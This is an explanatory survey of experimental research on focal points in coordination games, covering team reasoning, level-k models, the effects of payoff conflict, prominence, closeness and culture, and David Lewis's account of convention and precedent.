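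Thom and colleagues then invited people to a laboratory with a friend and had them play either with the friend or with a stranger. Only 21 per cent of those playing with a friend used team reasoning, compared with 46 per cent of those playing with a stranger, although friends should have used it more if closeness encourages it. Friends also matched no more often than strangers. Feeling close to the partner was linked to team reasoning among strangers, with a correlation of 0.25, but not among friends.

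Friends seem to have tried to predict each other. Their choices followed their beliefs about whether the partner cared more about matching or about the size of the prize. But these beliefs were not accurate, since people's ratings of a friend's priorities had no positive correlation with the friend's own ratings. Knowing someone well may therefore have encouraged people to rely on a personal prediction when a rule that any stranger could find would have worked better.

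The link with closeness is some evidence for team reasoning, since cognitive hierarchy theory gives no obvious reason to expect it. But the link is weak, and Thom and colleagues could not show that closeness causes people to reason as a team. They also accept that a cognitive hierarchy might produce all three styles of play if people have different ideas of what a level-0 player does.

### The reasons people give

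Van Elten and Penczynski tried to observe the reasoning directly. They put 142 students in teams of two, and each team tried to match another team's choice. Before any discussion, each student recommended a choice and explained it in a message to their teammate. The computer would later pick one teammate's final decision at random as the team's, so students had an incentive to write persuasively. Three research assistants classified the 851 messages.

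In one game, the students chose among three slices of a pie, one of them in a different colour. When every slice paid 5, 78 students recommended the odd slice. When the other two paid 6, only 37 did, while 83 recommended the slice with a dollar sign. Each slice had a symbol, so the two 6s were not interchangeable, and students could follow the rule "choose the dollar sign", though it was less reliable. This makes the result harder to compare with that of the card game.

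In 209 messages, students proposed using a label to help both teams make the same choice, which van Elten and Penczynski count as team reasoning. These messages were most common when both teams would get the same payoff, and they rarely contained more than one step of reasoning about what the other team would think. Students rarely argued for choosing an option because its payoff was unique. When the teams preferred different options, students mostly began by assuming that people choose the option with the larger prize for themselves.

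Van Elten and Penczynski found only two possible cases in which a student moved from asking what the others would do to asking what both teams together should do. Many messages fit either team reasoning or cognitive hierarchy theory. One student recommended the odd slice because its colour was unique, adding that it would catch people's attention and give the two teams a chance to coordinate. The classifiers recorded this message both as team reasoning and as one or two steps up a cognitive hierarchy.

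## The Sears Tower and Shanghai: two ways people miss an available match

People can fail to match even when a good solution is available. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that this happens when the players prefer different matches, even if only slightly. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that it also happens when the players want the same thing but several options stand out at once.

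### One dollar in a hundred

The 2008 experiments began with an unpaid pilot in Chicago. Participants imagined playing a game with a University of Chicago student in which each player had to go to either the world-famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Each would get $100 if they went to the same building and nothing otherwise. Ninety per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two participants drawn at random would match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

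In another version, a match at the Sears Tower gave one player $101 and the other $100, and a match at the AT&T Building reversed these amounts. Only 58 per cent of the people who would earn more at the Sears Tower chose it, as did 61 per cent of those who would earn more at the AT&T Building. The expected match rate fell to 52 per cent. When the difference was $10 instead of $1, 47 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second chose the Sears Tower, and the match rate was 50 per cent, no better than tossing coins.

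Players would have earned only $1 more from their preferred match, but the fall from 82 to 52 per cent would have cost each of them about $30 on average. The choices of those who would earn more at the Sears Tower are especially puzzling. It was also the more famous building, yet 42 per cent of them chose the AT&T Building, perhaps because they expected their partner to hold out for the extra dollar. Schelling had expected the need to match to outweigh a modest disagreement, and most of his own respondents on both sides still chose heads when the prizes were $3 and $2.

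Choices made for imaginary money are weak evidence of how people would choose for real money. The instructions, which appear in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's *Web Appendix*, also repeated the unequal prizes beside each building at the point where people circled their answer. This probably drew attention to the money. The main experiments used real prizes and plainer labels. Each student chose X or Y and won money if their choice matched that of an anonymous classmate.

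When the prizes were equal at $5, more players chose X than Y. In the other games, one player (the "X player" in the table) earned more from a match on X, and the other (the "Y player") earned more from a match on Y. The results are from Crawford (2008), *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*.

| Extra prize for a player's preferred match | X players who chose X | Y players who chose X | Expected match rate |
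|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $0.10 | 28% | 78% | 38% |
| $1 | 61% | 33% | 46% |
| $5 | 60% | 36% | 47% |

Players in all three unequal games did worse than they would have done by tossing coins, but they failed to match for different reasons. When the difference was 10 cents, most players gave way, so X players tended to choose Y and Y players tended to choose X. When the difference was $1 or $5, most players chose their own preferred match. Players in the 10-cent game earned an average of about $1.90, compared with about $3.20 in the game with equal prizes.

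### A level-k explanation

These results are hard to reconcile with team reasoning. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (2013), point out that players who asked which rule would be best for both of them would notice that only the labels could help them match. Any real improvement in the chance of matching is worth more than the 10-cent difference in pay, so both would ignore that difference and choose X. Yet most of the players who would have earned more by matching on X did not choose it.

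Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich instead proposed a level-k explanation, in which each player expects their partner to reason exactly one step less than they do. They assumed that a level-0 player responds to both labels and prizes. This player leans towards X when the prizes are equal, and slightly towards whichever letter offers the larger prize when they are unequal.

Suppose a level-0 player chooses the letter with their own larger prize 53 per cent of the time. In the 10-cent game, a level-1 Y player therefore expects the partner to choose X with probability 0.53. Choosing X is worth 0.53 × $5 = $2.65 to the Y player, while choosing Y is worth 0.47 × $5.10, or about $2.40, so the Y player chooses X. By the same calculation, a level-1 X player chooses Y, so two level-1 players always choose different letters.

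A level-2 player expects their partner to give way like this, so they choose their own preferred letter. If 70 per cent of players are at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2, then 70 per cent of Y players and 30 per cent of X players will choose X. The observed shares were 78 and 28 per cent.

Raising the payoff difference to $1 reverses the pattern. The level-1 Y player still expects $2.65 from X but now expects 0.47 × $6 = $2.82 from Y, so chooses Y. Level-1 players now choose the option that pays them more, while level-2 players choose the one that pays their partner more. The predicted share choosing X becomes 30 per cent among Y players and 70 per cent among X players, again fairly close to the observed shares.

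As Crawford shows, the explanation works only if level-0 players choose their own larger prize between 50.5 and 54.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, level-1 players would choose their own larger prize even when the difference was only 10 cents, and above it they would give it up even when the difference was $1. It is hard to see why people's instincts would fall in such a narrow range. The same assumptions predict that, with the $1 difference in the skyscraper game, only 30 per cent of the people who would earn more at the Sears Tower go there, but 58 per cent did.

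The later experiment by van Elten and Penczynski included the same X and Y games. Unequal prizes again reduced matching, from an expected rate of 93 per cent with equal prizes to 49 or 50 per cent in every unequal game. But players did not tend to give way this time, and a small majority recommended their own team's preferred letter even when the prizes differed by only 4 euro cents.

The students' messages to their teammates help explain the fall. When prizes were equal, students started from the idea that people are drawn to X in 48 of the 56 messages that involved predicting the other side. When the prizes differed by 4 cents, they did so in only 9 of 92, while in 70 they started from the idea that people go for their own larger prize. One student expected the other team to give in over 4 cents, so recommended taking the letter that paid their own team more. The students still knew that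 X comes before Y, but few thought it relevant once the prizes differed.

### Dividing two discs

The damage depends partly on how a game presents the conflict. In the skyscraper and letter games, both players have to choose the same thing, but Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, used games in which the players have to choose different things. Two players sit on opposite sides of a table on a computer screen, with two discs between them. Each player claims discs, and both win what they claim unless they claim the same disc. If each player has a different disc nearer to them, the obvious solution is for each to take the nearer one.

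The researchers compared these games with games in which both discs lay equally far from both players. In a similar experiment published in 2013, nearness helped people divide the discs even when they preferred different divisions, although it helped less than when they had no conflict. *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) notes that conflict reduced coordination less in that experiment than in the 2008 games. Nearness connects each disc with a particular player, which the letter X does not do. This connection may make it easier to accept the smaller prize, though the two sets of games also differ in other ways.

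Isoni and colleagues then asked whether conflict would do less harm if people were unsure that it existed. Outside a laboratory, people rarely know exactly what an outcome is worth to somebody else. In one version, each player knew only their own prizes. A player might see that the far disc was worth £11 and the near one £10, but not which was worth more to the partner. If the far disc was worth more to both, they would do best to swap; otherwise, they had a conflict. The player could not tell which was the case, so the extra pound did not help them work out how to match.

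The researchers expected players to match more often in this version than when they knew about the conflict, but players matched slightly less often, if anything, because they found it hard to ignore what they knew about their own prizes. When neither player knew which disc was worth more to either of them, nearness helped more, but they still matched less often than players who knew that their prizes were equal. So suspecting a conflict may be enough to weaken a focal point.

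Making a match more valuable does not always help people match either. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that higher stakes made players more likely to choose a salient label when both would get the same prize, but did not change the match rate when their prizes differed.

### Two presidents and a Chinese city

Prizes can also distract people whose interests don't conflict. The 2008 study included a game with three slices of a pie, one of which differed from the others in position and colour. According to van Elten and Penczynski, who later adapted the game, 94 per cent of people chose the odd slice when every slice paid $5, giving a match rate of 89 per cent. When the odd slice paid $5 and the other two paid $6 each, the players agreed about which prizes were better but had two to choose between, and the match rate fell to 35 per cent, about what random choice would produce.

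Gneezy and Rottenstreich suspected that fame could distract people in the same way as a larger prize. They gave business students at the University of California, San Diego, the names of two American presidents and a Chinese city. Two students who chose the same name won $5 each. The city was always the odd one out, but the researchers varied whether the presidents and the city were famous.

Each student received the names on separate cards, face down, and shuffled them for fifteen seconds before looking. An experimenter had read the instructions aloud, so everyone knew that their partner was doing the same. The shuffling prevented students from matching by choosing whichever name came first, the way most of Schelling's respondents apparently did when they voted for Jones after a tie. Students had to rely on the names themselves, looking for either the best known or the one that was different.

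Some of the other students picked any name they liked and then guessed what another student had picked, as in the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. The rest looked for the name that differed from the others, and won $5 if they and their partner both chose the name that an earlier participant had singled out. This second task, which those experiments did not include, shows whether people can find the odd one out when they know to look for it.

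| Names on the cards | Guessed that another student had picked the city | Chose the city to match | Chose the city when looking for the different one | Normalised agreement rate when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 46% | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 51% | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 16% | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 76% | 74% | 94% | 1.75 |

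When none of the names was very famous, most students who were trying to match chose Tianjin. When all three were famous, 38 per cent chose Shanghai, 33 per cent Lincoln and 29 per cent Washington. These students matched about a third of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random (a normalised agreement rate of 0.98). With the same cards, students who were looking for the name that differed from the other two matched about 87 per cent of the time. The students who were trying to match could presumably have done this too, since Shanghai was no harder to recognise as a city than Tianjin.

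Students can split between famous names even when the names aren't equally famous. When the options were Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, only 22 per cent of students chose Tianjin, and the rest divided almost evenly between the presidents. Most students avoided the obscure name but had no good way to choose between the two famous ones. When the options were Buchanan, Pierce and Shanghai, students could agree on Shanghai either because it was the famous name or because it was the only city.

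Gneezy and Rottenstreich checked their own judgement of fame by asking further students which names were prominent. Depending on how they asked the question, 89 to 99 per cent named Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, compared with 17 to 49 per cent for each of the other three. Students also generally expected others to agree with them about the famous names.

Photographs of one man and three women produced similar results. When all four people were unknown, 57 per cent of participants chose the man when trying to match. When all four were celebrities, only 35 per cent chose the man, the actor Zach Galifianakis, although 82 per cent could identify him as the different one. When an unknown man appeared with three famous actresses, only 25 per cent chose him, the share expected from random choice.

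Liking may have influenced these choices, since students tended to like Lincoln and Washington but were neutral about Tianjin. In a pilot study with American Airlines, United Airlines and jetBlue, students had no strong feelings about any of the three. Although 82 per cent identified jetBlue as the different one, only 20 per cent chose it when trying to match, while 40 per cent chose each of the others. Prominence therefore seems able to distract people even when liking plays little part.

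### Neither theory covers both sets of names

Team reasoning explains why so many people chose Tianjin over Buchanan and Pierce. "Choose the odd one out" is a good rule for both players, and more people chose Tianjin when trying to match than when guessing. But the same rule works just as well with Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai. A team reasoner who compared it with "choose the most famous name" would see that people could easily disagree about which name that was, and would choose Shanghai. Most students either did not make this comparison or did not expect their partner to make it.

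Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that people can reason as a team when nothing is prominent, but fall back on the reasoning of cognitive hierarchy theory when something is. In this account, players form different views about which famous name others will favour. This fits the rough similarity between guesses and attempts to match in the sets with famous presidents.

Their data for Shanghai, however, do not easily fit cognitive hierarchy theory. Shanghai was the most common pick, at 40 per cent, and the most common guess, at 51 per cent. A player who knew this should have chosen Shanghai, and so should players at every higher level. But students trying to match chose it less often than the guessers did. The theory can explain this only if those students misjudged what other people would pick.

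The results for the celebrity photographs suggest that players reasoned in different ways. Only 6 per cent of guessers thought that another student had picked Galifianakis, but 35 per cent of players chose him when trying to match. A fair number had probably thought of the odd-one-out rule, while others stayed with the actresses. Two players trying to match had about a 26 per cent chance of choosing the same photograph. About half of the guessers named Jennifer Lawrence, and two guessers would have agreed 36 per cent of the time. The whole group may have done slightly worse because some players looked for a better rule and too few others joined them.

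These conclusions assume that guesses measure what cognitive hierarchy reasoners believe. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri question this assumption in discussing the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments, which used the same method. Even a level 1 reasoner may predict one answer from somebody who is just picking and another from somebody playing a matching game, so it is uncertain which form of reasoning the students used. This does not affect the finding that most of them could identify Shanghai as different but did not use it to match.

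Gneezy and Rottenstreich also accept that people sometimes choose the odd one out over more famous options. In the Dutch experiment by Bardsley and colleagues, people chose among Mannheim and four capital cities. Only 17 per cent guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to match. The English participants, given Calais and four capitals, chose Paris 61 per cent of the time. Paris was famous enough, compared with the other capitals, that choosing by prominence alone worked fairly well.

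### What practice changes

Gneezy and Rottenstreich tested whether people notice the odd one out after missing a few times. Students played seven rounds, changing partners each time and seeing how the whole group had chosen. One set of groups always chose among the actors Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver. The median group's match rate rose from 37 per cent in the first round to 85 per cent in the last.

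The students had learned which name their group was choosing, but they hadn't learned to look for the odd one out. The share choosing Driver fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Students whose first choice was unusual generally switched to the most common one, so if Lawrence had a small early lead in a group, the group usually ended up choosing her. Switching worked well for matching within the group, but it didn't help students match when the names were different.

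Other groups saw a new set of names each round, always with an odd one out, such as Honda, Toyota and the Pacific Ocean, so they could not repeat the group's previous favourite. More participants chose the odd one out in the fifth and sixth rounds, but the improvement did not last. In the seventh round, which used the three actors, only 30 per cent chose Driver, and the median match rate was 34 per cent, close to chance.

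### How a clearer label helps

An option that stands out is therefore most useful as a focal point when the players have little conflict over which match to reach and one way of standing out clearly beats the others. Both conditions are matters of degree, and there is some evidence that a very clear label can partly make up for a conflict.

Rojo Arjona and colleagues tested this with pies of two, three, seven or eleven slices, one red and the rest white. The red slice stands out more among ten white slices than beside one. In four of the games, one white slice gave the larger prize to one player, and all the other slices, including the red one, gave it to the other player. The prizes ranged from almost equal, at 10.1 and 10, to very unequal, at 15 and 6.

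Each of the 210 participants in the main experiment saw only one size of pie. The share choosing red was about 20 per cent higher with eleven slices than with two, both when the prizes were equal and in these four games. Neither level-k theory nor team reasoning predicts this without further assumptions, since red is already the obvious label in the smallest pie. Conflict still reduced the number of people who chose red. The clearer label made little difference in most games where one match was fairer or worth more in total than another.

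In a second experiment, 98 people played with all four sizes of pie. They chose red about equally often at every size, and in almost all the games they chose it more often than people who had seen only one size. The researchers think that people who saw the red slice as a solution in a large pie applied the idea to the smaller ones. These players never learned how anyone else had chosen, whereas Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students saw their group's results after every round but mostly failed to apply the odd-one-out rule to new names. The same colour marked the solution in every pie, while the students had to work out each time what made one name different.

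## Soldiers and students: whether a shared background helps people match

Most players in the experiments so far were strangers who knew little about their partners. If a shared background helps people match, they should do better with a partner they know or one from their own country. A shared background could help because the same options stand out to both people, and because each knows that those options stand out to the other. Two Londoners playing online have only the first advantage if neither knows where the other lives.

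### Classmates at an army camp

In *Social closeness can help, harm and be irrelevant in solving pure coordination problems*, Gächter, Starmer and colleagues (2022) studied 308 officer candidates in the Swiss army. The army had randomly assigned them to classes of about 25, which lived and trained together for four weeks. Each candidate then received a booklet with a photograph of a partner and tried to give the same answers as that person.

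Some photographs showed a classmate. The others showed someone the candidate had probably never met, who was a soldier from an earlier camp in the first wave of the experiment (2016) and a Swiss undergraduate in the second (2017). On a seven-point scale of closeness, candidates rated classmates 4.0 on average and the distant partners 2.5. Both groups of candidates came from the same camps, so the experiment varied how well they knew their partners while keeping their own backgrounds similar.

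Three open questions asked candidates to write any year, any positive number and any Swiss town. In the other three tasks, candidates chose one of three slices of a pie. One slice stood out because it was white and lay at the bottom. In pie A, a match on any slice paid each player 30 francs. A match on the white slice paid 30 francs in pie B and 25 in pie C, while a match on either of the other slices paid 35 in both pies. The table shows the agreement rate in each group.

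| Task | Classmate, 2016 | Distant partner, 2016 | Classmate, 2017 | Distant partner, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Positive number | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Swiss town | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Pie A | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Pie B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Pie C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Closeness helped candidates match on the year, but only in 2016. It reduced agreement on pie A and made little difference to the other tasks. On pies B and C, candidates matched about as often as they would have by choosing at random, whoever their partner was. The larger prizes drew them away from the white slice, as in the American experiments of 2008, and knowing their partner did not help them agree on one of the other two.

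### When knowing the partner gets in the way

Gächter and colleagues suggest that closeness could make one option more obvious or give people more options to consider. They did not test either explanation, but the answers offer some clues. The 2021 version of the paper reports that 65 per cent of candidates paired with a classmate wrote "2016" in the first wave, compared with 48 per cent of those paired with a distant partner. In the second wave, 61 per cent of both groups wrote "2017".

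The two waves may have differed because they used different kinds of distant partner. A soldier from an earlier camp could have made candidates think of that camp's year as well as the current one, whereas an undergraduate would not have suggested any particular year. If so, closeness appeared to help in 2016 only because candidates with distant partners had an extra year to consider.

In pie A, the white slice was the public answer, the one any stranger could find. In 2016, 67 per cent of candidates with a distant partner chose it, but only 52 per cent of those with a classmate did. Four weeks together probably taught candidates little about which slices a classmate preferred, but they may have tried to predict the classmate's choice anyway, as the friends studied by Thom and colleagues seem to have done.

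Candidates could make more use of private knowledge in the question about towns. Suppose two classmates both come from Lugano, and both know it. Each could write "Lugano" or "Bern", which was the capital and the site of the camp. In every group, 63 per cent of candidates wrote "Bern". Let q be the chance that the partner thinks of the shared home town and writes it, and suppose the partner otherwise answers like everyone else. Then "Lugano" matches with probability q, and "Bern" with probability 0.63(1 − q). A private link like this can therefore be worth using, but only if the partner is more than about 39 per cent likely to use it too.

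Some candidates may have tried this. In 2017, those paired with classmates named 16 different towns, while those with distant partners named eight. In 2016, the two groups named similar numbers of towns, five and six.

We can't tell from the agreement rates whether these private answers worked. Gächter and colleagues compared each candidate's answer with those of everyone else in the same group, not with the answer of the person in the photograph. Two classmates who both wrote "Lugano" would have matched each other but lowered the group's agreement rate. Classmates may therefore have done better on towns than the table suggests. This is less likely to explain the result on pie A, since classmates would rarely have had a private reason to choose a particular slice.

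Knowing more about the subject of a question seems to help more reliably than knowing the partner. In *Is knowledge curse or blessing in pure coordination problems?*, Chuah, Hoffmann and Larner (2019) found that people with more knowledge matched more often in four of five problems, apparently because they were better at identifying the focal option. They had also considered whether ignorance might help, because people who recognise only one option will all choose it.

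### Chili or curry

An experimenter who wants to separate shared associations from the knowledge that a partner shares them needs people who differ in what comes to mind and who sometimes know where their partner is from. Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021) did this with British and American English in *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels*. They assumed that a word stands out more to people who see it often, and estimated how often people see it from its frequency in a large collection of books.

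They also checked whether people use such words deliberately. In one experiment in their 2020 working paper, 160 US residents saw sets of three country names, such as Spain, Angola and Norway. People trying to match a partner chose the least common name 6 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for people who were just picking. People trying to avoid a partner who wanted to match them chose it 30 per cent of the time. The participants seem to have known which names would come to other people's minds, and to have used this knowledge both to match a partner and to avoid one.

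For the comparison between countries, 40 US residents and 40 UK residents each played ten games, each with the names of three foods. Sontuoso and Bhatia ranked the foods by how much more common each word was in American books than in British ones. Among paprika, curry and chili, for example, "chili" was the most American word and "curry" the most British. Both players earned 10 pence for each match. Some players knew which country their partner lived in, and others didn't.

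The researchers then calculated how often people from the different groups would match. Random choice would give a rate of 0.33.

| Pair | Neither knows the partner's country | Both know the partner's country |
|---|---|---|
| Two US residents | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Two UK residents | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| One from each country | 0.38 | 0.37 |

When people did not know their partner's country, two Americans matched 9 percentage points more often than an American and a Briton. This estimates the effect of shared associations alone. Knowing that the partner was also American added another 8 points. For the British, shared associations added 1 point and knowing that the partner was also British added 4. These estimates are rough because each group had only 10 to 19 people.

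The British participants' choices help explain why shared associations did so little for them. Those who knew nothing about their partner chose the most American word 42 per cent of the time and the most British one 35 per cent, perhaps because they assumed that a stranger online was probably American. Among those who knew their partner was British, the figures were 26 and 43 per cent. So they could often tell which word a British partner would favour, but they needed a reason to choose it, such as knowing that their partner was British.

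Knowing the partner's country did not help pairs from different countries. British participants with an American partner chose the most American word 49 per cent of the time, so many of them adapted. Americans with a British partner divided their choices almost evenly among the three words. Some of them probably adapted too, which can be self-defeating. If the American switches to "curry" and the Briton to "chili", they fail to match, just as they would if each had kept their own word.

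To avoid this, the players need to know which of them will adapt. The instructions said that the partner "may or may not know where you reside", so a Briton could not tell whether the American was adapting too. Knowing more about what the partner knows does not necessarily solve the problem. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) distinguish common knowledge from shared knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. With shared knowledge, this chain stops after some number of steps. They point out that one more step can always change what a player should expect, so shared knowledge is a risky basis for coordination.

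### Expecting foreigners to act like compatriots

People can also fail to match with a foreign partner because they don't realise they need to adapt. *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games* (Jackson and Xing, 2014) reported online experiments with over 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Players could match in three ways. Two gave them very unequal payoffs, and the third gave them equal payoffs but a slightly smaller total. People in India chose the strategies leading to unequal payoffs significantly more often than people in the United States, who more often chose the equal one.

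According to a news release, *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), players in each country wrongly expected players in the other to behave like their own compatriots. The Santa Fe Institute reports in a summary that people did better with partners from their own culture. Jackson thinks this helps explain why people generally prefer to deal with others from similar backgrounds. However, players in this game could disagree about which match was best, so the result reflects different ideas about how to divide a reward as well as about what stands out.

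Having a foreign partner can make coordination more efficient. *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures* (Camera, Gilmore and colleagues, 2024) studied American and Chinese players who could choose an efficient but risky action. Americans, especially women, chose this action more often with a Chinese partner than with an American one, while Chinese men chose it less often with an American partner than with a Chinese one.

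Two groups can also match equally well among themselves but find different problems easy. In *Collectivism-individualism*, Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman (2020) asked 93 Israeli and 95 Chinese students to assign circles on a board to nearby squares. Two students from the same university matched if they assigned every circle the same way. Over ten boards, the average match rate was 0.52 in both groups.

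The two groups' results were less alike on individual boards. On a symmetrical board where the usual rules, such as "choose the nearest square", gave no answer, the Israelis matched at a rate of 0.74 and the Chinese at 0.49, about the rate expected by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues think the Israelis tended to favour the right-hand side. The experiment did not include mixed pairs, but an Israeli playing this board with a Chinese student would have matched only about half the time, because the Chinese had no common answer.

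### Schelling's questions in 45 countries

In *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, Abitbol (2009) put versions of Schelling's questions to 199 members of the TED website from 45 countries.

| Answer | New Haven | 45 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 86% | 69% |
| Upper left square | 59% | 18% |
| Noon | Nearly all | 30% |
| The number 1 | 40% | 8% |
| $1,000,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $50 in each pile | 88% | 83% |
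| The bridge on the map | 88% | 25% |

People in the international group still agreed more often than chance, but most of the focal points were weaker than in New Haven. Equal piles and a million dollars were exceptions. A lack of shared culture may explain some of the decline, but the respondents also had no money at stake. Their most common number was 7, which Schelling had heard from people who were just picking a number, so some of them may not have tried very hard to match. Abitbol also reworded the questions, so the effect of culture is hard to isolate, as it was when Amsterdam and Nottingham received different questions.

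Abitbol told about half of the respondents that their partner came "from another culture", but this made no significant difference to how well they agreed. These respondents did not know which culture, so they had no particular reason to change their answers. The people choosing between chili and curry had more information, because they knew that their partner lived in Britain or the United States.

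## Lewis's cut-off telephone calls: how precedent guides choice

Most of the players so far faced a new problem, but people who have already solved a similar one can also try to repeat what worked. Lewis illustrates this with his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off every local call after three minutes, without warning. Both people usually wanted to keep talking, which required one to call back while the other waited. They couldn't reconnect if both waited, or if both called and found the line busy.

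Residents soon settled on a rule that the original caller would call back. Newcomers heard about the practice from others or picked it up from experience, and it lasted about a decade, until the cut-offs stopped. Lewis notes that other rules would have worked almost as well. The person who had received the call could have called back, or the older of the two, or the one whose name came first in the alphabet. The actual rule was slightly more convenient because the original caller knew where to find the number.

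The two people succeed by doing different things, since one calls back and the other waits. But Lewis points out that this depends on how we describe their actions. If the options are "call back only if you made the original call" and "call back only if you didn't", they succeed by choosing the same one. So people who need to play different parts can still follow a shared rule, as long as it tells each of them which part to play.

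### Expectations about expectations

Suppose Ann calls Paul and the phone system cuts them off. If Ann expects Paul to wait, that first-order expectation gives her a good reason to call back. If she also expects Paul to expect her to call back, that second-order expectation gives her another reason. Lewis thinks people coordinate most securely when their expectations of several orders all support the same action, because each is a separate reason for it. He doubts that people often have expectations beyond about the fourth order.

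The chain in common knowledge, as the previous section explained, is endless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of this idea. His analysis starts from a state of affairs that can serve as a "basis" for common knowledge, and does not suppose that people think through the whole chain. Everyone has reason to believe that the basis holds, and it gives everyone reason to believe both that the others have reason to believe it holds and that some further fact is true. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people agree to meet at a certain place and time. Their agreement is the basis, and the further fact is where and when they expect to meet. In Oberlin, years of successfully restored calls could have served as the basis.

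People have the higher-order reasons only if they have reason to think that others reason as they do. Ann may conclude from past calls that the caller calls back, but she can infer from this what Paul has concluded only if he would draw the same lesson from the same calls. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, argue that this attention to how people reason is a neglected strength of Lewis's theory. They argue that it lets the theory explain how common knowledge arises, and that Lewis relied on induction (reasoning from past cases to new ones) and salience to explain how conventions last.

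### The definition, clause by clause

In Lewis's fuller definition, a convention is a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation. Five conditions must hold whenever the situation arises, and it must be common knowledge in the population that they hold.

| Condition | In Oberlin |
|---|---|
| Everyone conforms to the regularity | The original caller calls back and the other person waits |
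| Everyone expects everyone else to conform | Each person counts on the other to do their part |
| Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions | Both people want to be reconnected and care much less about who calls |
| Everyone prefers that everyone conform, if at least all but one do | If one person does their part, both want the other to do theirs |
| Everyone would feel the same way about some alternative that is incompatible with the regularity | If the person who received the call had always called back, people would have wanted to keep to that |

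The fourth condition is that people want others to conform, as well as wanting to conform themselves. Lewis imagines a social circle in which everybody dresses like the majority, but many would enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. Although nobody there wants to dress differently, this is not a convention in his sense, because some members would be pleased if others did.

The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, since a different regularity would also have served. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued against Lewis in 1975 that people need not know that an alternative was possible. He imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Its members still seem to speak that language by convention, although they would deny that any alternative existed. The economist Ken Binmore objects to the requirement of common knowledge, arguing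 that new conventions could hardly ever get established in a large society if it were necessary. Lewis relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

These objections do not refute the core of the theory. When people conform to a regularity, others come to expect them to conform, and this expectation gives everyone a reason to keep conforming, however the regularity began. Lewis describes four campers who keep searching the same ground for firewood until they agree that each will always go in a different direction. Years later, they have forgotten the agreement and a new camper has replaced one of them. The newcomer never promised anything, but he goes in his predecessor's direction because that is how to have the ground to himself.

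### Why precedent is a kind of salience

Suppose Ann and Paul's telephone conversation is cut off twice. If Ann called back the first time while Paul waited, they will probably do the same again. Lewis explains this as he explained the choice of a salient option. Of the two ways to restore the call, one stands out because they used it last time. People may tend to repeat what worked when they have no strong reason to do otherwise. Even if Ann and Paul have no such tendency, expecting it of each other is enough to lead them to repeat their choices.

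The earlier success could even be fictional. Lewis imagines telling a friend a story about people who lose each other in the subway and happen to meet again at Charles Street. If he and the friend lose each other the same way the next day, both might go to Charles Street, whether or not either believed the story. They would go there because each knows the story and expects the other to think of it.

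Once there are many precedents, people don't need to know the same ones. Two drivers in the United States may never have seen any of the same cars, but each has seen many people keeping to the right and can assume that the other has too. Neither needs to remember any particular occasion in detail. So two people's separate memories can serve as a shared memory if they contain the same pattern.

### When one precedent supports two rules

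No new situation is exactly like an old one. Suppose that yesterday Ann phoned Paul, the system cut them off, and Ann called back. Today Paul phones Ann, and the system cuts them off again. "Ann calls back" and "the caller calls back" both describe what they did yesterday, but today Ann would call back under the first description and Paul under the second.

| | Paul follows "Ann calls back" | Paul follows "the caller calls back" |
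|---|---|---|
| **Ann follows "Ann calls back"** | Ann calls, Paul waits: reconnected | Both call: busy lines |
| **Ann follows "the caller calls back"** | Both wait: silence | Paul calls, Ann waits: reconnected |

They now have a second coordination problem, which is to read the precedent the same way. If 80 per cent of people would read it as a rule about callers and the rest as a rule about Ann, two people drawn at random would choose the same reading with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If people were evenly divided, the probability would be 0.5, and the precedent would be no more useful than tossing coins.

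Lewis thinks further precedents can help, particularly when they differ from one another. Suppose Ann and Paul also remember a day when Paul made the original call and Paul called back. "Ann calls back" doesn't fit that day, and neither does "the older person calls back" or "the first in the alphabet calls back", since a rule based on a lasting difference between them would pick the same person every time. "The original caller calls back" fits both days.

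However, more than one rule will always fit the precedents, no matter how many there are. Whatever Ann and Paul do today will resemble what they did before, if we allow strange enough descriptions. Lewis answers that people mostly notice the same few analogies, which we call natural, and ignore the rest, which we call artificial. They have also learned that other people notice the same ones. A precedent is therefore ambiguous in practice only when two conflicting analogies are both hard to ignore.

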